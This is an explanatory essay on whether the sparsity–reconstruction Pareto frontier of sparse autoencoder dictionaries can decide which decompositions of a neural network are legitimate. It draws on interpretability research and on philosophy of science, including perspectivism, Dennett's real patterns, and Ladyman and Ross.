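# The sparsity–reconstruction Pareto frontier as a test of which neural network decompositions are legitimate

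## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does the sparsity–reconstruction frontier show?

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions in the space of a neural network's internal states, used to express each state as a sum of only a few directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, build these dictionaries because a network's own units are hard to interpret. Many different dictionaries fit the same network. Some use fewer directions at a time and others reconstruct the states more accurately, so researchers usually compare them by plotting the number of directions used against reconstruction accuracy. The sparsity–reconstruction frontier is the set of best available combinations on that plot.

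### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. As it processes a token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of a small model with 512 neurons, so the activation is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. The texts that make a given neuron's number large usually have no single thing in common. One neuron, for example, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

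The leading explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "is written in French". A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents 513 features as directions in that space, some of them must overlap.

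Overlap causes few errors when features are rare. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network stores the first minus the second. A stored value of 1 then means that only the first is present, and −1 means that only the second is. When both are present, the stored value is 0, so both look absent. If each feature independently appears on 1% of inputs, this error occurs on one in 10,000 inputs.

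Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also makes each neuron respond to several features. In both cases, the meaningful directions probably don't line up with individual neurons, so researchers have to find them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to copy the first network's activations through a sparse intermediate step. Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

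$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the $M$ units is called a latent, and the column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of latent $i$. Together the columns form the dictionary. Latent $i$ is active on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero, and only active latents contribute to the sum.

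The dictionary's width, $M$, is its number of latents, and it is normally much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on their 512 neurons. "Latent" refers to the learned unit and "feature" to the property that the network itself supposedly represents, a convention that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) spell out in *Gemma Scope*, their release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Separate terms are useful because whether latents match features is an open question.

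Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues). The standard loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' values, and it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The loss has no term for French or any other concept. The hope is that the directions that can rebuild activations using few active latents will also be the meaningful ones.

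A count of active latents would be a more natural penalty than their sum, but a count changes in whole steps, so it gives ordinary gradient-based training no usable gradient. Penalizing the sum, called the L1 penalty, has a side effect called shrinkage, in which an SAE can lower the penalty by making the active latents smaller than accurate reconstruction requires. Several later designs were made largely to avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any latent below a learned threshold, and its training method estimates a usable gradient for the count. A Gated SAE uses one calculation to pick the active latents and a partly separate one to set their sizes.

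### L0 and reconstruction error

Two numbers summarise a trained SAE. Sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per activation:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

Lower means sparser. The other number is reconstruction error, most simply the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Its size depends on how large the activations happen to be, which makes it awkward to compare across layers or models. Researchers therefore often divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation $\bar{x}$, and get the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

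$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the copy is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than guessing the average activation. At 0.15, the dictionary accounts for 85% of the variation in the activations. Some papers use loss recovered instead of reconstruction error, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the copy replaces the real activation.

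Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead*, note that for a given training method and width, lowering L0 typically increases reconstruction error. In the extreme case of an L0 of zero, no latent is ever active, so the decoder outputs the same vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ for every token and the FVU cannot fall below 1.

### Dominance, with five dictionaries

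Since the two numbers conflict, there is usually no single best dictionary. Some comparisons are still easy. Let dictionary $P$ have L0 $L_P$ and error $e_P$, and let $Q$ have $L_Q$ and $e_Q$. Then $P$ dominates $Q$ if

$$L_P \le L_Q \quad\text{and}\quad e_P \le e_Q,$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. In words, $P$ is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of dictionaries that no other dictionary in the collection dominates.

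Suppose a researcher has trained five dictionaries on the same layer:

| Dictionary | L0 | Variance unexplained | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 | on the frontier |
| B | 50 | 0.20 | on the frontier |
| C | 100 | 0.15 | on the frontier |
| D | 60 | 0.25 | B dominates it |
| E | 100 | 0.18 | C dominates it |

B dominates D because it uses fewer latents (50 against 60) and leaves less variance unexplained (0.20 against 0.25). C dominates E because they tie on L0 and C has the lower error. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is much sparser and B is much more accurate. The same is true of B and C, and of A and C.

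Whether a dictionary is dominated also depends on which other dictionaries are in the collection. B does not dominate E, because B's error is higher. If the researcher had never trained C, E would be on the frontier with the same latents and scores.

The coefficient $\lambda$ determines which point training favors. A simplified loss is FVU plus $\lambda$ times L0, which is the JumpReLU objective up to a rescaling. At $\lambda = 0.004$, A has the lowest loss, at 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, compared with 0.40 for B and 0.55 for C. At $\lambda = 0.002$, the losses are 0.34, 0.30 and 0.35, so B is lowest. At $\lambda = 0.0005$, C is lowest. D and E are never lowest at any positive $\lambda$, because B always has a lower loss than D, and C a lower loss than E.

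### From points to curves

In practice, researchers fix the width, train the same kind of SAE several times with different sparsity settings, and plot each run as a point. Lieberum and colleagues varied $\lambda$. For the successor release, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead set a target L0 and penalised departures from it. The points from one training method trace out a curve. If one method's curve lies below another's, that method gives lower error at every level of sparsity.

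In 2024, researchers used this frontier to argue for new SAE designs. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reported that at many sites Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs for the same loss recovered. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents beat ReLU SAEs on the frontier and roughly matched Gated SAEs.

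Recent papers still report the frontier. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports improvements on it for two language models at three widths and four sparsity levels. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same plot outside language, to vectors that describe pixels of the Earth's surface. With 16 active latents per pixel, trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained on one dataset, against 22% for a baseline whose dictionary was fixed rather than learned from the data.

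The points on a curve usually come from separately trained dictionaries with different directions, so moving along the frontier means swapping one set of latents for another. An exception is the single SAE described in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), which works with any number of active latents up to 128 and matched or beat SAEs trained for each sparsity level.

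### Feature splitting

Two dictionaries for the same network can represent the same kind of text with different numbers of latents. Bricken and colleagues kept the sparsity coefficient fixed, increased the width, and compared how the dictionaries represented base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 latents, the dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. With 4,096 latents, it had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more latents for base64.

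This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. The narrower latents differ in meaningful ways. For instance, the digit latent promotes a digit as the next token much less than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, since two neighbouring digits would normally form a single token. Latents can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

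Bricken and colleagues took an optimistic view of feature splitting. They conjectured that there is some ideal set of true features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find, and that a small dictionary gives a coarser summary of it. Lieberum and colleagues were less sure, and thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty leads wide SAEs to use latents for common combinations of features they already have instead of learning new ones. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed feature splitting as an open problem.

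Does the network have one base64 feature or three? Perhaps a single dictionary is right and the others are wrong. Or a coarse dictionary and a fine one could both be fair descriptions, just as a map of a country and a map of a city are. The second answer needs some limit, because otherwise any badly trained SAE could count as another fair description.

### Two uses of the frontier

Using the frontier to draw that limit, though it seems natural, is a more demanding use than its original one, which was to compare training methods. Two methods' curves show directly which one reconstructs more accurately with a given number of active latents. Even for that comparison, researchers are careful not to read too much into a better curve. Gao and colleagues write that the end goal is to find features that are useful in applications, not to improve the frontier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues,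 2025) calls the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

A toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives a reason for the caution. Its small network compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions, so the features an SAE finds can be checked against the true ones. A TopK SAE with about 13 active latents had a tenth of the reconstruction loss of an L1-trained SAE with about 15, so it was clearly better on both sparsity and reconstruction. Yet both SAEs recovered the true features poorly. TopK scored 0.11 and L1 scored 0.15, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs.

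The other use of the frontier is to decide which decompositions of a network are legitimate. On this proposal, A, B and C are genuine perspectives on the same network, even if their latents differ, while D and E are worse and don't count as perspectives. This is a claim about the network as well as the SAEs. L0 and reconstruction error can be computed without knowing any of the network's real features, so the claim needs an argument beyond the plot.

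## Why might every dictionary on the frontier count as a genuine perspective?

The proposal is that every dictionary on the frontier (A, B and C in the example) is a genuine alternative perspective on the network (the sufficiency claim), and that every dominated dictionary (D and E) is worse and does not count as a perspective (the necessity claim).

Either claim can fail while the other holds. Suppose A is sparse and fairly accurate only because its latents respond to odd combinations of words that play no part in the network's computation. Then sufficiency is false, because A is on the frontier, but necessity can still hold, because D and E, which are off it, may be worthless. Now suppose A, B and C are all good descriptions, and so is D, because its latents match features the network really uses. If D is off the frontier only because it needs 60 latents where B needs 50, then sufficiency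 is true and necessity is false.

It would also be strange if E, which only C dominates, stopped being a perspective once somebody trained C. A more charitable reading compares each dictionary with every dictionary that anyone could train on the same activations. Researchers have only a sample of those, so they can't conclusively show that a dictionary is on the frontier, although they can show that it is off the frontier by training a better one.

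### Canonical units

If one dictionary were the right one, we wouldn't need a test that admits several. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined whether SAEs find such a dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues hoped that a large enough dictionary would find an ideal set of features, which would be canonical in this sense.

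Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. To test completeness, they used a method called SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An SAE's output is a sum over its latents, so another SAE's latent can be added to it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error falls if it lacked the information in the added latent, and usually rises if it already had that information, because the sum then counts it twice.

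Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents with a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents whose best match fell below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added to the smaller SAE, and they call these novel latents. The rest are reconstruction latents, which cover roughly what the smaller SAE already covers.

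Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error is higher than the larger SAE's by 0.77 on inputs where this latent is active and by 0.48 on other inputs. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so part of a small dictionary's error comes from information it leaves out altogether.

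Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents, since adding them would duplicate what is already there. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two SAEs wherever their similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. By adding novel latents and swapping groups, they could move gradually from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288. The same procedure worked on two of the Gemma Scope SAEs, with a lower threshold of 0.4.

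### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the wider SAEs closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE at once. This suggested that the wider SAEs were merging concepts as well as splitting them, so widening an incomplete dictionary may not be enough to complete it.

A toy example shows why every dictionary on the frontier might count as a genuine perspective. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The second dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. If both reconstruct equally well, the second dominates the first.

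To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of another SAE rather than a network's activations. Each latent of that SAE is therefore one training example. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

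Leask and colleagues then gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked which of five latents the descriptions matched. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. When they replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE and retrained its encoder, accuracy fell only slightly.

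This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are not atomic, though it has limits. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves much of a typical latent unexplained. Somebody also chose the meta-SAE's width, and its parts may break down further. The direction for Einstein could lie near the direction for scientists because the topics are related, even if the network treats Einstein as a single feature.

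Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique, complete and atomic dictionary, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their practical advice is to train SAEs of several widths and see which suits the task. In their own tests, the best width for detecting a known property with one latent, such as the sentiment of a product review, varied from dataset to dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws the broader lesson that SAE features, taken as mechanisms, are underdetermined, meaning that the evidence does not settle which set is right.

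### Between one true dictionary and anything goes

Picking whichever dictionary works best is sensible for an engineer but less satisfying for a realist, who thinks there are facts about how the network works and that a description can get them right or wrong.

One realist response is to keep looking for the right description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has a single "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned in training. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that the activations they imply match the network's at each layer. On this view, the results of Leask and colleagues only show that SAEs haven't yet recovered this explanation.

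But this standard of faithfulness is close to reconstruction error, and by it alone C would be better than A, and an exact copy of the network better than both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to compress, though they say compression isn't enough either, since a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents. So even someone who believes there is one true explanation has to weigh accuracy against brevity when judging the explanations people actually produce.

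The other response is to accept several descriptions and look for a limit, which is hard to find. Ross (2025), in a doctoral thesis on scientific pluralism, describes pluralists as seeking a middle way between monism, the view that only one approach to a phenomenon is correct, and relativism, the view that science has no objective success. Ross examines two leading pluralist theories, by the philosophers Helen Longino and Hasok Chang, and finds that neither is firmly separated from relativism.

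The frontier seems to offer a ready limit on which dictionaries count as genuine perspectives. Choosing between A and B requires an exchange rate between sparsity and accuracy, and nothing in the network seems to set one, so it is attractive to treat being on the frontier as sufficient for legitimacy. It is also attractive to treat it as necessary, because B is better than D at any exchange rate. The test admits many dictionaries and still rejects some, for a reason that does not depend on anyone's taste.

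The eight GPT-2 dictionaries show what the test would do in practice:

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | on the frontier |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | on the frontier |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | dominated |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | dominated |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | dominated |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | dominated |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | on the frontier |
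| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | on the frontier |

The 49,152-latent dictionary dominates all four mid-sized ones, though it only ties with the 3,072-latent dictionary on L0. Leask and colleagues trained every SAE with the same sparsity coefficient, so a fuller sweep of settings could change which dictionaries are dominated. Still, the result is awkward for the proposal, which would keep the 49,152-latent dictionary but reject the 3,072-latent one, even though the smaller dictionary's latents closely resemble the meta-latents that the larger one's latents break down into.

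### Perspectival realism

The word "perspective" alludes to perspectival realism, the view in the philosophy of science that scientific knowledge always comes from some vantage point but is still knowledge of a world that doesn't depend on it. Ronald Giere gave the view its modern form in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). He started from colour vision, where the colour a person sees depends on the human eye as well as on the surface and the light, and argued that instruments work in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* recounts the example of brain scans. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan detects gamma rays to show its activity, so each gives selective information about a real brain.

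Giere extended this to theories. Newton's laws define one perspective and Maxwell's equations another, and scientists judge from within a perspective whether a model fits the world. Giere writes that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective" (quoted in Massimi 2017, *Perspectivism*). Michela Massimi, a philosopher of science at Edinburgh, thinks this goes too far towards relativism. On Massimi's version, the standards a claim has to meet before anyone can know it is true depend on a perspective, but facts and truth do not.

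Massimi's example is the viscosity of water. Hydrodynamics treats water as a fluid with viscosity as one of its basic properties, while statistical mechanics treats it as a huge number of molecules and derives viscosity from their average motion. A physicist can recover the first theory's claims from the second, and the same facts about water make both theories' claims true, even though the two descriptions look incompatible.

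The colour and shape dictionaries fit this pattern well. "Blue square" is active exactly when "blue" and "square" are both active, so each dictionary can be translated into the other. A novel latent such as "make sure" fits less well, because the smaller dictionary has nothing to translate it into. A perspectivist could call the smaller dictionary partial, as a CAT scan is partial, but that is a weaker claim than calling it an equal alternative.

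Massimi also insists that "scientific perspectives cannot sanction their own scientific truths". Ancient Greek astronomers explained the motion of the planets with crystalline spheres. The spheres were useful as a first mechanism, but they never existed, and by Newton's time they had failed by the astronomers' own standards, such as agreement with observations. A defender of necessity can argue that D also falls short by its own standards, since its training aimed at sparse and accurate copies and B is better at both. But the example weakens the case for sufficiency, because the spheres could have been the best mechanism on offer for centuries without existing, and a dictionary that nothing has yet beaten could be in the same position.

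Older objections to perspectivism also apply here. Massimi discusses Margaret Morrison's objection that nuclear physics uses about thirty models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another. Calling them perspectives doesn't remove the contradictions, and if physicists just pick whichever model is convenient, perspectivism becomes instrumentalism, the view that models are only tools. Anjan Chakravartty argues that if an object behaves differently under different measurements, its dispositions to do so are ordinary facts about it, so there is no need to speak of perspectives. For SAEs, this would mean that "this layer yields a base64 latent at one width and three at another" is an ordinary fact about the layer and the training method, which everyone can accept without calling either dictionary a perspective.

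### Judging decompositions by what they support

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue for pluralism about neural networks. They reject the assumption that a network has a single correct set of parts, which they call the One True Decomposition. They write that this assumption often leads researchers to treat feature splitting as a defect. Biologists work without it. One scientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, and another can explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the scientist wants to know.

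On their account, a good decomposition supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across different research contexts. They expect several decompositions to be legitimate, which fits the spirit of sufficiency. But their account doesn't support the frontier itself, because none of these three aims is an axis of the plot. A dictionary on the frontier could be useless for steering the network, and a dominated one could be just what a researcher needs to detect deception. They also put more weight on usefulness than Massimi would. Massimi contrasts perspectival realism with purely pragmatic pluralism because she thinks having many perspectives should help scientists track the truth as well as serve their purposes.

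The biological comparison also covers only the easy cases. Ion channels and firing neurons fit together as lower and higher levels of one mechanism, but some explanations of a network don't fit together at all.

### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations of this kind in a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and rule out the case where both are. Or it could check for the first input without the second, check for the second without the first, and accept either. The network was small enough for the researchers to search for every explanation that passed the field's usual tests.

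One search began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when run without the rest. It found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000. The other search began with candidate algorithms. The researchers matched each step of an algorithm to some neurons, changed that step's value in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

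Most of these explanations are strictly incompatible. They serve the same purpose and simplify in the same way, but they differ on which algorithm the network runs or where it runs. So a pluralist can't reconcile them by assigning them to different levels or purposes.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. All of these networks are much smaller than a language model, where a full search is impossible, and none of the explanations involve SAEs. Still, the experiments show that many competing explanations can pass strict causal tests, so it is risky to assume that few would pass looser tests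 on bigger networks.

Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuits and found that sparsity could not single out one explanation. They also asked whether an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it uses one more node. A strict dominance test would dismiss it, since the two circuits are equally accurate and one is smaller. But two incompatible circuits tied for the smallest size would both be on the frontier, and if being on the frontier is sufficient, both would count as genuine. A realist would then have to say that the network runs both algorithms, or that "genuine" means something weaker than true.

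Méloux and colleagues leave open whether researchers should settle for explanations that predict and control behaviour or demand stricter causal criteria, such as that an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify every part it leaves out. They also note that physicists have long used rival formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions.

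### The hidden premise

No author seems to have defended the frontier outright as a test of which decompositions are legitimate. The proposal is pieced together from the parts above and Daniel Dennett's story of two bettors who trade the simplicity of a pattern against its error rate. SAE researchers use the frontier for engineering. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) treats it as something to improve, with more latents or a better activation function. In the toy comparison of TopK with L1 training in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, TopK had the better curve at every sparsity level tested. With about four active latents, it recovered all 22 of the features that the toy network represented well, while L1 recovered 77%. Such results compare training methods, and TopK's advantage in recovering features vanished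 at higher L0, so they give only limited support to the natural thought that dominated dictionaries are further from the truth.

The argument is that a network has real structure, no dictionary captures it canonically, and every dictionary strikes some balance between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. No balance is privileged, so every dictionary that strikes its balance as well as possible is legitimate, and one that could do better on both criteria is not. This last step depends on the unstated premise that sparsity and reconstruction accuracy are the only criteria that matter.

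Necessity depends on the premise because a dictionary that is dominated on sparsity and reconstruction can still be better on a third criterion. If D's latents give researchers better control over the network's behaviour than B's do, then B no longer dominates D.

Sufficiency also depends on sparsity and reconstruction being the only criteria, but for a different reason. Adding a criterion would not remove A from the frontier, barring exact ties, but A could still fail at something that any perspective has to do. The extreme case is the dictionary with an L0 of zero, which captures only the network's average activation. It is on the frontier because any dictionary with lower error has to use some latents. A defender can exclude it by requiring some minimum accuracy, but this adds a standard of legitimacy that does not come from dominance.

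## Does trading simplicity against error separate real patterns from spurious ones?

The story of the two bettors comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), an essay about whether beliefs exist or are only a useful fiction for predicting what people will do. Dennett argued that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and that these patterns are real even if no structure in the brain matches each belief. To make this plausible, he first had to say what makes any pattern real, and he started with pictures made of dots.

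### The compression test

Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, which produces five black bars. It also added random noise. In the cleanest picture only a few dots are wrong. In two others the noise level is 25%, and the bars are still visible. In the last picture the noise hides them completely.

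Dennett thinks the last picture no longer contains a bar pattern. His test compares ways of sending a picture as a message. The safest is a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, it is much shorter to send the rule ("ten black, ten white, and so on") followed by a list of exceptions. The data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

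The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If noise flips each dot with probability $p$, the best code for the exceptions takes about $900\,H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Identifying the wrong dots takes about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, about 730 bits when 25% are, and the full 900 when half are. In that last case, sending the rule as well makes the message longer than the bit map.

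The test also rules out shortening the code by labelling the six pictures A to F, because those labels only work for a receiver who already has the pictures. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names 900 bits long.

### Jones and Brown

People often need only an approximate description of the data, such as that a picture has bars with 25% noise, or just that it has bars. So two people can find different patterns in the same data because they tolerate different amounts of noise.

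Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is more complicated but wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that Brown must work much harder for each prediction, and that anyone betting on an illusion would be broke by now. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling either wrong.

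Suppose each bet wins or loses £1 and Jones is wrong 25% of the time. Jones makes an average of 50p per bet and Brown makes 90p. If Jones's rule is quick enough to allow twice as many bets, Jones makes £1 in the time it takes Brown to make 90p. Which rule is better depends on how costly errors are and how much time there is to calculate. Scientists make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering.

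Dennett's example of Jones and Brown is the best philosophical support for the sufficiency claim. Jones has the simpler rule and Brown the more accurate one, so neither dominates the other, and both patterns are real. But they are real because they beat chance. A bettor who tosses a coin has an even simpler rule than Jones, so no one dominates the coin-tosser either, yet the coin-tosser makes no money. The dictionary with no active latents is in the same position. Dennett's test gives a reason to exclude it, but only requires a pattern to do better than chance.

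The same example counts against the necessity claim. Suppose a third bettor, Green, uses a rule that is more complicated than Brown's and wrong 10% of the time. Brown dominates Green, but Green still makes 80p per bet, and Jones's defence applies equally well to Green.

Dennett's pluralism also allows two accounts of the same facts to disagree. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which never really disagree. Dennett thinks this comparison is too weak. Jones and Brown could each interpret the same person in a way that is reliable over the long run, yet make opposite predictions on an important occasion. They would disagree about which parts of the person's behaviour were pattern and which were noise. Dennett calls what they see "two different, but equally real, patterns". The dictionaries for colours and shapes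 are like the temperature scales, since each translates into the other. Dictionaries A and C are more like Jones and Brown, because C reconstructs some of what A leaves out as error.

A pattern can be real in Dennett's sense without matching anything in the process that produced the data. Dennett made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots around five centres and then applying a filter that repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots and gave all three the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step had drawn a bar. Dennett thinks it can be rational to describe these pictures as bar codes too, even for someone who knows how they were made. If the same is true of dictionaries, good scores could show that the activations contain a pattern but not that the network computes with those latents.

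### Why L0 is not description length

The parallel between the bettors and the frontier fails because they measure simplicity differently. Dennett's test measures the length of the whole message. To send an activation using a dictionary, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver needs a copy of the dictionary. L0 counts only how many latents are active. Naming one latent takes 10 bits if the dictionary has 1,024 latents and 17 bits if it has 131,072, but each active latent adds one to L0 in both cases.

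In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation in the data. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstruction error zero, so it would dominate almost any ordinary dictionary without compressing anything. This is the same trick as naming the pictures, which fails Dennett's test even though it does well on the frontier. A score based on total description length would include the bits needed to specify the dictionary and identify the active latent, which the frontier leaves out.

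### Ladyman and Ross's stricter test

If every pattern that encodes data more compactly than the bit map is real, there are a great many real patterns. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross added a condition to exclude redundant ones. They require a real pattern to be projectible, which means roughly that it supports calculations about cases nobody has observed. It must also help encode some data more compactly than the bit map. Finally, there must be no simpler real pattern from which a physically possible device could work out the same data.

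Jones and Brown both pass, because Jones's pattern is simpler but can't deliver all of Brown's predictions. Green is more likely to fail. The dominance test closely resembles the necessity claim, since under both a pattern loses its standing when a better one exists. But Ladyman and Ross require the better pattern to do the same work as the one it replaces, while dominance only compares their scores.

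To show why this matters, Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in *Real patterns and indispensability* using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and $K(T \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $T$ given $X$ as input. Ladyman and Ross used logical depth instead, which is the number of steps the shortest program takes to run, but the difference doesn't affect the example.

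Three random strings, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, of 200 megabytes each, joined together and repeated once, form a dataset $T$ of 1,200 megabytes. Random strings don't compress, so the shortest program for $T$ is about 600 megabytes long. Given $s_1$, the program only needs another 400, so $s_1$ is a real pattern in $T$. Adding 200 megabytes of random junk to the end of $s_1$ gives a 400-megabyte string that also cuts the program to 400 megabytes. This padded string is clearly redundant, because $s_1$ shortens the program just as much without the junk. But Ladyman and Ross's definition would exclude it only if something simpler than the padded string could rebuild the whole of $T$, and nothing shorter than about 600 megabytes can.

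Suñé and Martínez repair the definition by asking whether a pattern adds anything once a simpler one is available. A pattern $X$ is dispensable if there is another pattern $Y$ such that

$$K(T \mid Y, X) = K(T \mid Y) \quad\text{and}\quad K(Y) < K(X).$$

The padded string is now dispensable because it adds nothing to $s_1$. But we still need $s_2$, because adding it to $s_1$ cuts the remaining program from 400 megabytes to 200.

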